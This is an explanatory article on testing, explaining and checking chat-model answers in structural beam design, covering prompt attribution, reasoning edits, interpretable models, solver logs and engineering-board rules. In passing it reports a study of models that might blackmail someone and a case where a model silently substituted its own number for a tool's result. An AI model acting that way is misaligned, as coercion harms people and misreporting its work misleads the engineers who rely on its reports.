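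Removing the suggestion is most useful at 40 kN/m, where the IPE 330 is too small. At 20 kN/m, replacing the suggestion with an IPE 270 works better, since a model that copies should then answer "IPE 270". Giving the span as 6,000 mm instead of 6 m tests for a different problem. The length is the same, so if the model chooses a different section, either its answer depends on the wording or it made a conversion error.

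A model that gives the predicted section in every row probably responds to span and load as the derivation describes, at least within the range tested. It may still have reached those answers another way, for example from a memorised table of spans and sections. This makes little difference to an engineer who stays within that range, but it could matter outside it. The tests also cover only the factors that somebody thought to vary. None of these rows would show that the model had assumed a restrained top flange, although the engineer could add a row that specifies a free flange, or one with a deliberate contradiction in the brief.

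### Editing the written reasoning

To test whether a model's written reasoning contributed to its answer, researchers delete, corrupt or resample parts of that reasoning, because changing the prompt does not show this.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence at a time. They return the question and the remaining sentences to the model and ask for the answer again. They also try each sentence alone. Necessity is the fraction of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the fraction that lead to the original answer without the others. The overall score is

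necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer and one sentence is enough by itself, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. Testing n sentences takes 2n + 3 calls, including three runs with the sentences in random order, so this example takes 15. Basu and Chakraborty put the cost at one or two dollars per model for a task with hundreds of examples.

Researchers can also corrupt a sentence. *FACT-E* (2026) does this by changing an operator, swapping a concept, reordering the logic or adding a statement that contradicts the premises. In the beam derivation, an engineer could change the required second moment of area from 9,643 to 6,943 cm⁴. A model that relies on the written figure should then choose the IPE 300, which has 8,356 cm⁴.

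An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Suppose the model still recommends an IPE 330 after the engineer deletes the line containing the figure 9,643. The line may have had no influence on the answer, or the model may have used the same figure from further down. The model may also have recalculated the figure, since the prompt still contains the span, the load and the deflection limit. If the engineer corrupts the line instead of deleting it, the model may detect the error and ignore it.

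Two studies interpret an unchanged final answer in opposite ways. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) inserts a wrong answer at the start, middle or end of the reasoning, and treats a stable final answer as a good sign. Basu and Chakraborty delete parts of the reasoning, and treat an answer that stays the same after every deletion as a sign that the reasoning is decorative.

Basu and Chakraborty address redundancy by arguing that a model with k independent routes to the answer can have a necessity of at most 1/k. They conclude that a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible. But their inequality gives an upper limit on the number of routes, not a lower one. Two complete routes are enough to keep the answer unchanged after any single deletion. A model can therefore show low necessity even if it used its written working, as long as it had a second way to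 reach the same result.

A changed answer is more informative, but it shows only that the model can use the line, not that it did so in the original run. The software that extracts the answers can also make an answer appear to change when it hasn't. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's tests, fixing this software reduced a model's measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%. In a beam calculation, a program that takes the first section name it finds could make the same kind of mistake by reporting the IPE 300 that the model had rejected.

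### Resampling a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model write the replacement. They cut the chain of thought just before a sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. They then compare the answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. Replacements that mean much the same as the original do not count. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

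importance = Σ p′(a) ln[p′(a)/p(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a with the sentence, and p′(a) is the share with a different sentence in its place. Suppose the sentence is "Deflection will probably govern". With it, the model chooses the IPE 330 in 90% of runs and the IPE 300 in 10%. With a different sentence, the shares are 60% and 40%. The importance is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the sentence made no difference, the result would be 0.

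Bogdan and colleagues prefer this to forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence. A forced answer can make an early planning sentence look useless because the model has not yet done the calculation it leads to.

After resampling, the model can still write the missing idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the text, and count the attempts. They also found that in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone, inserting a handwritten sentence of doubt or caution usually had little effect on the decision. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. The handwritten sentences often did not fit the context, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. An edit that leaves the decision unchanged is therefore weak evidence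 that the edited step doesn't matter.

Macar and colleagues also have a way to test the effect of a hint that the reasoning never mentions. They take reasoning that a model wrote with the hint, copy the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeat this with more and more sentences to see where the reasoning starts to favour the hinted answer. In their examples, the effect usually built up gradually. An engineer could do the same with reasoning that the model wrote after reading "I was thinking of an IPE 330", to see whether the suggestion had affected the working or only the final choice.

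These tests need the full chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an edited version, which usually means an open model. But Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test can run on closed models because it uses the steps in the visible reply. If the model also produced hidden reasoning, testing the reply reveals little about it.

### How many runs a test needs

A single run before a change and another after it prove little, since the model might have given two different answers to the same prompt. In the invented Shapley case, each share is half the sum of two differences between measured proportions. If the engineer runs each of the four prompts n times, its standard error is

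½ √(Σ p(1 − p)/n)

where the sum covers the four probabilities. With 20 runs per prompt, the 95% margin is about ±0.17, so the data's share of 0.25 could really be 0.08 or 0.42. With 100 runs it is about ±0.08. Reducing it to ±0.05 takes about 240 runs per prompt, or 970 in total.

More repeats bring diminishing returns. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how stable models' reasoning scores are, the typical width of a 95% interval was about 5 percentage points with 3 runs. With 10 runs, it fell to 2.3 points in a comparison of reasoning strategies and 3.2 in a comparison of models. With 30 runs, it was a little under 2 in both. Also, an engineer who repeats one problem learns only about that problem. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems and calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the median model's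 score by only 14%, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. To find out whether a model tends to follow suggestions, an engineer should therefore test it on many different beams, a few times each.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need to repeat experiments. The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* reports that researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. The outputs matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a firm that runs its own open model can prevent this with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

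The number of calls soon becomes a problem for the more thorough methods. Calculating Shapley values requires a prompt for every combination of items, which means 4 prompts for two items but 1,024 for ten, before any repeats. Naudot and colleagues reduce this by calculating the values within a small window that slides along the prompt. Ten items with a window of three take 64 prompts, but the shares may no longer add up. Resampling requires even more calls. The chains of thought in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence would take about 14,400 runs to analyse one answer.

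In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a small network in advance on a model's past prompts and answers. The network then estimates the influence of each prompt sentence without further calls to the larger model. The estimate depends on how well the small network imitates the larger model, and an engineer would need to train a new network if the larger model changed.

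### Prompts that nobody would write

Every attribution method has to replace what it removes with something. *Anchors in the Machine* uses an empty string, so some of its 16 prompts contain little more than a number and punctuation. Removing the load and span from a beam prompt leaves a similarly odd request. The model may ask for the missing data, guess a typical floor load or decline to answer, and the engineer learns little from any of these responses about how it handles a complete brief. Replacing the load with a different load keeps the prompt realistic, but the result then describes the effect of that particular change. An engineer who reports a Shapley value should say what replaced each missing item.

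Correlated inputs make this worse. In a real office, a colleague who suggests an IPE 330 has usually seen the load data, so the suggestion contains some of the same information. Shapley values rely on prompts that separate the two, and these may combine a heavy load with a suggestion that no competent colleague would make. If the model follows sensible suggestions but questions absurd ones, the calculated share averages over both, although the engineer only ever meets sensible ones. Tests are more useful when they use suggestions that a colleague might really make, including some that are one size too small.

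### Models that change between tests

Unlike a steel specimen, a model can change between tests, because its provider can replace it without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. They detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on a large gateway returned.

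*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its output text. The method relies on prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost tied at temperature zero, so repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. The method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. Hourly checks would cost about half a dollar a year per endpoint. The method doesn't reveal what changed or whether the change affects beam calculations.

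*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of ordinary prompts, a method that is easier for a design office to copy. The office could keep a dozen beams with known answers and rerun them before relying on old test results. Within a single experiment, it should alternate the original and altered prompts, each in a new conversation. If it runs all the originals on Monday and the altered ones on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like the effect of the colleague's suggestion.

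## The view that an explicit model should make the decision

In the last section's experiments, the chat model chose the beam, and the reasons for its choice were investigated afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when mistakes could have serious consequences, people should instead use a model they can read. For an engineer, that could be a formula, a short list of rules or a conventional program, which would determine the beam section even if a chat model helped to write it.

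### Rudin's argument

Rudin was writing about models that predict outcomes such as reoffending or equipment failure, several years before engineers had chat models. Rudin calls a function a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. An interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it easier to understand. For example, it might have only a few terms, or its output might have to rise with a particular input.

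The main argument is that a separate explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful. If it reproduced the black box's calculation exactly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are. Even full agreement would not make the explanation faithful, because two methods can reach the same answer through different calculations, as with the IPE 330.

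Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. The evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about where they came from, and this improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models the team found were sparse ones with meaningful inputs. This is one researcher's account of one project, but the mechanism is plausible.

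Simple models also have fewer inputs to mistype. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If people have a 1% chance of mistyping each input, the chance of at least one error in 130 inputs is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With five inputs it is about 5%.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretability is probably unnecessary when people can verify or modify the decision afterwards. They also set aside fixed calculations that do not depend on data. A beam size is easy to verify, so by this standard an office could let a black box propose one. The argument for an interpretable model is stronger for predictions that nobody can recompute from first principles, such as whether the ground at a site will move in an earthquake.

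### Checking an additive model

One of the most common interpretable forms is the additive model. With two inputs it is

y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂)

where b is a constant and each f is a curve that someone can plot. The stiffness requirement for the beam has this form if we take logarithms to base 10:

log I = 0.349 + log w + 3 log L

with I in cm⁴, w in kN/m and L in metres. At 20 kN/m and 6 m, the three terms are 0.349, 1.301 and 2.334. They add up to 3.984, which corresponds to an I of about 9,640 cm⁴.

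Suppose that nobody knew this formula and an office fitted the two curves to its records of past beams. An engineer could check the result in three ways:

- Read each input off its curve and add the values. This reproduces any prediction by hand.
- Compare the curves with mechanics. Both should rise, and doubling the load should add 0.301 wherever you start. A dip at 30 kN/m would point to a problem in the records.
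- Ask whether the effects really add. They do for log I, but not for I itself. An extra 10 kN/m raises the required I by about 4,800 cm⁴ at a span of 6 m and by about 11,400 cm⁴ at 8 m.

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, applied this kind of model to 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model uses five inputs, including groundwater depth and the strength of the shaking, to predict whether the ground at a site spread sideways. It has one curve for each input and one two-way table for each of the ten pairs of inputs. It adds the values from these curves and tables to get a score s, then converts s to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

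The paper illustrates its method with a made-up case whose terms are −0.36, 0.13 and 0.25. It gives the total as −0.02 and the probability as 49.5%, just under the threshold. But the terms add up to +0.02, which makes the probability 50.5% and reverses the prediction. A reader can catch this error by adding the three numbers, a check that a black box would not allow.

The curves also showed that the model wrongly treated spreading as less likely where groundwater was less than 0.7 m below the surface. Such shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, because it saturates more of the soil that could liquefy. Only 21 of the training sites had groundwater this shallow, and only 2 of those had spread, probably because of something the data did not include, such as soil type. Hsiao and colleagues replaced the faulty parts of the curves with parts that follow the physics.

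Accuracy fell somewhat, which counts against Rudin's claim. The additive model was right at 80% of the test sites, compared with 84% for the best black box, and the correction lowered accuracy by 4–5%. But the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites and probably have the same gaps, so the corrected model could still do better elsewhere.

Even a formula that anyone can read is easy to misinterpret. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that adding 1 to one curve in an additive model and subtracting 1 from another leaves every prediction the same. The height of a curve means nothing unless the modeller fixes it, usually by making each curve average zero. Correlated inputs are a harder problem. On an artificial data set, they fitted models using two different sets of three inputs. The errors were almost equal,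 at 0.528 and 0.539, but the models differed on what mattered. If the long beams in an office's records nearly always carry light roofs, the load curve could include some of the effect of span. The curves of an additive model show exactly how it makes a prediction, but they may not describe how beams behave.

### Building in the physics

Modellers can prevent some of these errors by restricting the model before they train it. The simplest restriction fixes the direction of a curve. Rudin and colleagues describe building a curve from upward steps only, so it can never fall. A load curve built this way could not dip at 30 kN/m, whatever the records contained.

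A stronger restriction is to require the model to satisfy a differential equation, as the physics-informed networks in an earlier section do. For a beam with downward deflection v, the equation is EI v″″ = w. To train a network g to approximate v, the modeller picks many points along the beam and makes this as small as possible:

(EI g″″ − w)²

The modeller also penalises any departure from the conditions at the ends, which for simple supports are v = 0 and v″ = 0. The network needs no measured deflections. Rudin and colleagues give the example of aerospace engineers designing an aircraft wing, who want a network like this because solving the flow equations numerically takes too long.

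An engineer can measure how closely the network satisfies the equation, which is a good reason to trust its output. But its weights are as unreadable as any other network's, so there is no derivation to put in a design record. The engineer also has to specify the conditions at the ends of the beam, and if those are wrong, the network will closely fit a different beam from the one being designed.

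### Tasks that need a language model

None of these models can read a specification. A brief might mention in one clause that a beam supports a brittle partition and, forty pages later, give a tighter deflection limit for such beams. Someone has to connect the two before applying any formula.

Rudin and colleagues concede that neural networks have an advantage on raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. They argue that neural networks can be made interpretable without losing accuracy, but their evidence comes mostly from image recognition. For text, the nearest equivalents are weight-sparse and concept-bottleneck language models, which are easier to interpret but somewhat less capable. No additive model or rule list comes close to a chat model at reading a project brief.

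Engineers can still apply Rudin's argument to the work that comes after reading the brief. The language model turns the brief into equations, constraints or an input file, and a solver computes the result from those.

### From the brief to the result

*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that divides the work in this way. One group of language models reads the request and writes the geometry, materials, supports and loads into a structured file. The system then translates that file into scripts for the analysis program the engineer uses. Other systems add checks before and after the solver. Put together, the steps for the beam might look like this:

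| Step | What happens | What the execution log should record |
|---|---|---|
| Read the brief | The language model extracts the span, load, supports, steel and deflection limit | The brief, the model's name and version, and every extracted value |
| Check the values | Ordinary software looks for missing or contradictory entries | Each warning, and who supplied the missing value |
| Write the input | The language model or a fixed script writes the solver's input file | The file, and a code that identifies its exact contents |
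| Solve | The solver computes moments and deflections | The solver's version, its output and any failed runs |
| Compare with limits | Fixed rules compare the results with 275 MPa and 16.7 mm | Each value, limit and outcome |
| Report | The language model writes up the results | The report, and the solver output behind each number |

The second step matters because chat models tend to fill gaps with plausible values. *Human–AI Teaming in Structural Analysis* (2025) describes a system that enters "null" for anything the engineer did not specify. If a required value is missing, such as the bay lengths of a concrete frame, the system stops and lists the missing fields for the engineer to supply.

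*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes a system that calculates where to put material in a part, a task called topology optimisation, and keeps a particularly thorough log. The log stores every tool call, who made it, the arguments and the outcome, including failed calls and waits. It also stores a hash of the specification, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. An engineer can replay the whole session without running the language model again, and the solver adds its numbers in a fixed order to avoid rounding differences in the replay.

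At the last step, a language model could substitute a number of its own without saying so, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when its code tool returned a different answer. *StructureClaw* (2026), which describes an agent for structural engineering, addresses this by requiring an analysis result or a check record in the log for every numerical claim, so a well-written report does not count as evidence that an analysis took place.

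This log is a faithful explanation, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, of the process from the input file onwards, because it records the calculation that produced the result. No chain of thought or attribution graph gives a faithful explanation of a whole design calculation.

### Results on beams and frames

Liu and colleagues, whose measurements of Llama-3.3 70B appeared in the first section, also tested the model with a solver. The model wrote code for OpenSeesPy, an open-source structural analysis library, and the agent ran it to get the support reactions. The researchers used eight types of beam problem, moved the load along the beam in 1 m steps, and ran every case 500 times. The agent was right more than 99% of the time throughout. Without the solver, the model had scored below 10% on some beams with a load on the overhanging end.

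The two differed in more than the solver, because the agent's prompt also contained a complete worked example, instructions for the main functions and some fixed rules. When Liu and colleagues removed the worked example, the agent got none of three further problems right, although it still had the solver. Without the instructions for the functions, it scored 2.6%, 29.6% and 62.3%. An office that connects a chat model to its analysis software should not expect 99% from the connection alone, although today's models need less help than Llama-3.3 did.

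*Human–AI Teaming in Structural Analysis* tested a similar arrangement on four three-dimensional concrete frames. It connected GPT-4o to OpenSeesPy through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside tools, and compared the results with those of ETABS, a commercial analysis program. GPT-4o alone overestimated the greatest displacement by more than 200% in every frame and by as much as 482%. With OpenSeesPy, the largest error was 2.83%, although the abstract gives it as under 1.5%.

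The 2.83% difference is probably due to the difference between OpenSees and ETABS rather than an error by the language model, because OpenSees models of the frames programmed by hand gave the same results as GPT-4o with the solver. On these frames, GPT-4o translated the description without detectable loss. But the description already gave the member sizes, spans, loads and materials, so GPT-4o had few assumptions to make.

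More recent papers address harder problems. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) extends code generation from beams to three-dimensional frames. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), models had to program specified finite-element computations, and the best one succeeded on the first attempt in 87.1% of trials. This is much harder than filling in the input for an established solver, and someone then has to verify the code. According to *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026), most existing agents handle only a few modelling steps, while a realistic structure can need hundreds or thousands.

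### Designing robots through explicit models

In the frame study, the engineer had already chosen the structure. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) had a language model help choose the design. The task was to select parts from catalogues for a small quadcopter, with about 77 billion possible combinations, and a wheeled line-following robot, with about 22 trillion.

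GPT-5.5 modelled each robot as a set of equations, constraints and objectives. A designer reviewed and corrected each model, sometimes with more help from GPT-5.5. A conventional optimiser then searched the catalogues for designs that no other design could beat on cost, speed or payload without being worse on one of the other two. The finished quadcopter model has 34 constraints and the other has 61.

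For comparison, GPT-5.5 chose the parts directly, with the same requirements and catalogues but without the explicit model or the optimiser. It did this five times for each objective on each robot, producing 30 designs. When checked against the finished models, 23 broke at least one constraint. The other 7 could not be verified as feasible because they used parts with missing data, such as a motor with no continuous power rating.

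Direct design did badly in this test, but the test favoured the explicit model because GPT-5.5 had to satisfy constraints it could not see. Some of these depended on the designer's later corrections and on measurements of earlier robots. Wilhelm and colleagues provide a comparison with an expert, who independently wrote a model of the line-following robot. Many of the expert's designs also fail by this standard. Of the 69 best designs under the expert's model, only 29 satisfied every constraint in the language model's version, and another 6 could not be fully checked. Only 7 of the 34 best designs under the language model's version satisfied every constraint in the expert's.

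Most of the disagreement was about the battery. The expert counted all the energy on the label, while the other model counted only part of it and allowed for losses. The quadcopter model contains a similar assumption in its formula for flight time:

t = 0.80 × battery energy / (hovering power + 5 W)

The 0.80 means that only 80% of the energy is usable, and the constraint requires t to be at least 600 seconds. The optimiser guarantees its result only for the model it receives, so if an engineer changed the 0.80 to 1, it could approve a battery that lasts only 480 seconds under the original assumption.

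Wilhelm and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they checked earlier drafts of the line-following model. One draft had 43 best designs. Under the finished model, 19 of them broke a constraint, and the other 24 were inferior to designs that the finished model found. The changes between the two versions included extra drag at the rear contact point and more cautious values for some constants. The study's strongest result is therefore that assumptions largely determine the design. An engineer can at least find the 0.80 in an explicit model and argue about it, which may not be possible when a chat model picks the battery directly.

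### Why this design and not that one?

A reviewer who sees an IPE 330 on a drawing is likely to ask why it isn't an IPE 300. An answer to this kind of question is called a contrastive explanation. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, describe a way to get one from an optimiser. Suppose the optimiser has to find the lightest IPE section that satisfies the strength and stiffness requirements. Their method then has five steps:

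1. Turn the question into a constraint: the section must be an IPE 300.
2. Add it to the original constraints, and also require the result to be at least as good as the optimum, which here means no heavier than the IPE 330.
3. Have the solver look for a design that satisfies everything. If there is none, it finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints, in which removing any one would resolve the conflict.
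4. Connect the constraints in this set that share variables, and label each one in plain words. They call the result a graph of reasons.
5. Give the graph to a language model, which writes the answer.

The IPE 300 is strong enough, but choosing it conflicts with the stiffness requirement because its second moment of area is 8,356 cm⁴, less than the required 9,643 cm⁴. If the reviewer asks about an IPE 360 instead, the section meets both requirements but conflicts with the weight limit, since it weighs 57.1 kg/m and the IPE 330 weighs 49.1 kg/m. The method thus separates alternatives that would not work from those that would work but are worse.

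Sometimes the alternative is just as good, so there is no conflict. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave a language model an optimal degree plan and asked why a certain course was not in the third semester. The course could have been there without making the plan worse, but the model replied that moving it would violate the prerequisites of other courses. With their method, the solver finds no conflict, and the correct answer is that either semester would work.

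They tested the method on degree plans and project schedules, with GPT-4o writing the answers to a sample of 130 questions. With the graph, the answers included 84% of the relevant reasons for degree plans and 85% for project schedules, compared with 64% and 69% with only an unconnected list of the conflicting constraints. Both prompts contained the conflict, so the experiment measures the benefit of showing the connections, not of using a solver. GPT-4o gave complete answers from the list alone when there were fewer than five reasons, so the beam would not need a graph.

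Even with the graph, the answers left out about 15% of the reasons. An engineer who needs the complete set can copy it directly from the solver into the design record. For project schedules, finding the conflict took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for solving the original problem. The researchers have not yet tested whether the answers help users.

### A wrong answer with a perfect log

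Liu and colleagues found two kinds of error in the few runs that their agent got wrong. In one, the agent misread where a load began. In the other, it added a roller support under the free end of an overhanging beam. They suggest that the model fell back on a more common arrangement from its training data. The code ran normally, and the solver correctly analysed a beam that differed from the one specified.

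The same thing could happen with the 6 m beam. In OpenSeesPy, three digits describe whether a support in a flat frame holds a point horizontally, vertically and against rotation, with 1 for held and 0 for free. A pinned support is therefore 1, 1, 0. Suppose the language model writes 1, 1, 1 at both ends. The ends can no longer rotate, so the greatest moment falls to wL²/12, or 60 kNm, and the midspan deflection falls to a fifth of what it was. The required section modulus is now 218 cm³ and the required second moment of area is 1,929 cm⁴. The lightest IPE section that satisfies both is the IPE 220, with 252 cm³ and 2,772 cm⁴.

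| IPE 220 at 20 kN/m | In the log, with fixed ends | In the building, with pinned ends | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest moment | 60 kNm | 90 kNm | – |
| Greatest stress | 238 MPa | 357 MPa | 275 MPa |
| Midspan deflection | 11.6 mm | 58 mm | 16.7 mm |

In the log, the beam passes both checks. In the building, the steel would yield before the beam carried its full load.

Every entry in the log would be accurate. The hash would match the file, each number in the report would trace back to the solver, and a replay would give 11.6 mm again. The contrastive explanations would be correct, but for the wrong beam. If the engineer asked why the beam was not an IPE 200, the answer would be that the IPE 200's section modulus of 194 cm³ is below the required 218 cm³, and for an IPE 330, that it is heavier than necessary. *Solver Agent* (2026), which describes an agent for theoretical physics, also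 warns that someone can call a reliable tool with the wrong input and that a tidy record can document a flawed argument. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* likewise notes that a replay does not validate the engineer's intended task.

### What the log leaves unexplained

The main advantage of the explicit model is that an engineer who opens the input file and looks at the supports will find the mistake in a few seconds. The assumption that ruined the design is in a known place, has only one meaning, and is the one the solver used. In a chat model's reply, "the beam is simply supported" might appear above numbers that were not calculated from that assumption.

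The log does not show why the language model wrote 1, 1, 1. The brief may have mentioned welded end plates, or the model may have copied a typical frame from its training data. The log also does not show why the model chose its loads, load combinations and material values. All the difficulties of explaining a language model remain, but they now apply to a few dozen entries in a file instead of the whole calculation.

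They are also easier to investigate in this form. The engineer can delete the welded plates from the brief, have the model write the file again several times, and check whether a support changes, without having to interpret a fluent derivation.

Omissions are harder to find than wrong entries. If the language model leaves out sideways buckling of the top flange, the input file has no line about it and every check still passes. The same is true of a missing load case, such as wind lifting a light roof. A firm can reduce the risk by making the top flange a required field, so that the system stops and requests the information when it is missing from the brief. But required fields cover only what their author thought of, and Wilhelm and colleagues point out that high-level requirements do not determine which physical effects belong in the model. An independent checker who starts from the drawings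 instead of the input file is more likely to notice what is missing.

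## The view that the work must be checked whatever the model says

People who hold this view see no reason to treat a chat model differently from a human designer. Nobody can read a designer's mind, and designers do not always know where their own first guesses come from. The profession has therefore relied on a competent person to check the work and a named person to answer for it. A checker who starts from the drawings does not need to know who or what drafted the calculation.

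Checking the IPE 330 at 20 kN/m takes two lines of calculation. The section tables give a second moment of area of 11,770 cm⁴ and a section modulus of 713 cm³.

- The midspan deflection is 5wL⁴/(384EI) = 13.7 mm, under the limit of 16.7 mm.
- The greatest stress is 90 × 10⁶ Nmm / 713 × 10³ mm³ = 126 MPa, under the yield stress of 275 MPa.

The beam passes the check whether the model calculated the section, used a rule of thumb or copied it from the engineer's message. But it passes only if the assumptions are right, and most of the difficulty with this view concerns those assumptions.

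### The model as an inexperienced junior

IStructE's guidance on language models gives more practical detail than anything from the licensing boards. It accompanies a general guide to calculation software that IStructE announced in July 2026. The guidance advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior, who will get things wrong and could not deliver a whole project. A language model is worse than a sensible junior in one respect, because it seldom asks for help.

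Much of the advice is to treat the model as a senior engineer would treat a new graduate. Under this advice, the engineer tells the model the structure's country, type and material and, for an old building, its age and the reason for the alteration. The engineer asks for one thing at a time, such as the formula for the moment resistance of a beam, rather than the design of the whole element, and names the standards to use. The engineer then challenges the answer and checks a copy of the design code to confirm that each equation is in it.

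The clause and equation numbers matter so much because a checker can look up a clause in a minute, and the result does not depend on how the model came to cite it. If the model invented the clause, the checker will not find it. A real clause that does not apply to this beam is harder to catch, because the checker has to know the subject. IStructE therefore expects checkers to be familiar with the process behind any calculation they review.

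IStructE's guidance on arithmetic is dated. It advises engineers to have the model describe the process and leave the arithmetic to a person, because language models cannot calculate reliably. As support, it quotes ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, on how far to trust language models with calculations. IStructE's staff verified the answer in June 2025, but it is still a model's account of itself, and that model is long out of date. Current models calculate far better, and an office can use a solver for the arithmetic. The advice to check still holds as long as some errors remain, whatever the exact error rate.

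IStructE is clear about who answers for the result. It is the person who used the model, exactly as with any other tool.

### Independent checks and shared blind spots

British highway authorities sort design checks into categories, from 0 for the simplest structures to 3 for the most complex. A colleague from the design team can do Category 0 and 1 checks, but Category 2 needs a separate team and Category 3 a separate organisation.

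At the lower levels, IStructE lets designers use a language model to find omissions or inconsistencies in their own drafts. Once they issue the work for review, a chartered or licensed human must check it and accept responsibility. IStructE strongly discourages using a model as the independent checker, on the grounds that it lacks the experience and context to recognise subtle but serious errors.

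Categories 2 and 3 require independent tools as well as independent people. The designer records which language model the design used, and the checker must not use that model or any product built on it. A firm therefore has to find out which model its own assistant runs on. IStructE is concerned that two products built on the same model would have the same blind spots.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of drafts contain a serious error and that a checker misses one error in ten, whatever kind it is. Then 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of calculations go out wrong. Now suppose the checker relies on the same model as the designer, and that 40% of the errors come from something this model always gets wrong. The check misses all of those and a tenth of the others:

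0.05 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 2.3%

That is more than four times as many. Checking more carefully hardly helps, because a check that caught all the other errors would still miss 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%.

The top flange of the beam is a plausible place for such an error. It is in compression and can buckle sideways unless a floor or some bracing holds it. By the general method in the European steel code, an IPE 330 with its flange held can resist a moment of about 221 kNm. If the flange is free over the whole 6 m and the load sits on top of it, the resistance drops to about 81 kNm. The load on our beam produces 90 kNm, before any load factors. A model trained mostly on examples with restrained flanges might treat this one as restrained without stating it. A second copy of the model would probably do the same, and comparing the two answers would then not reveal that the beam is too weak.

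Switching to another company's model should help, but probably only partly, because the leading models learned from much of the same public text and could all have picked up a habit common in textbooks. A human checker who has the drawings can see whether there is a floor.

### Responsible charge

In the United States, the equivalent rule is that engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". The professional bodies and licensing boards that have taken a position on AI agree that it cannot replace a licensed professional's judgement. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) gives the reason most directly: nobody can hold an AI system accountable. Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reports that the architects' boards take the same position.

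The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors concluded in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) that its existing rules were enough. The board considers AI software a tool like any other, and says licensees must review its output for completeness and accuracy. They should not use it on projects they are not already competent to do.

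The records that licensing boards want engineers to keep are closer to the subject of explanation. NCEES is the national council of 69 licensing boards, and its *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025) record workshops on AI for engineers and surveyors. NCEES also adopted a position statement that year, which the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, which is not law in Idaho, licensees should make independent checks before using an AI result and document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind it.

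North Carolina's board goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which require licensees to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Licensees must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and keep records of the inputs, the processing methods and the validation. For the beam, reproducing the output must mean arriving at an adequate section by hand, since getting the same words again is difficult even with the model. A licensee could meet all these requirements without knowing what happened inside the model.

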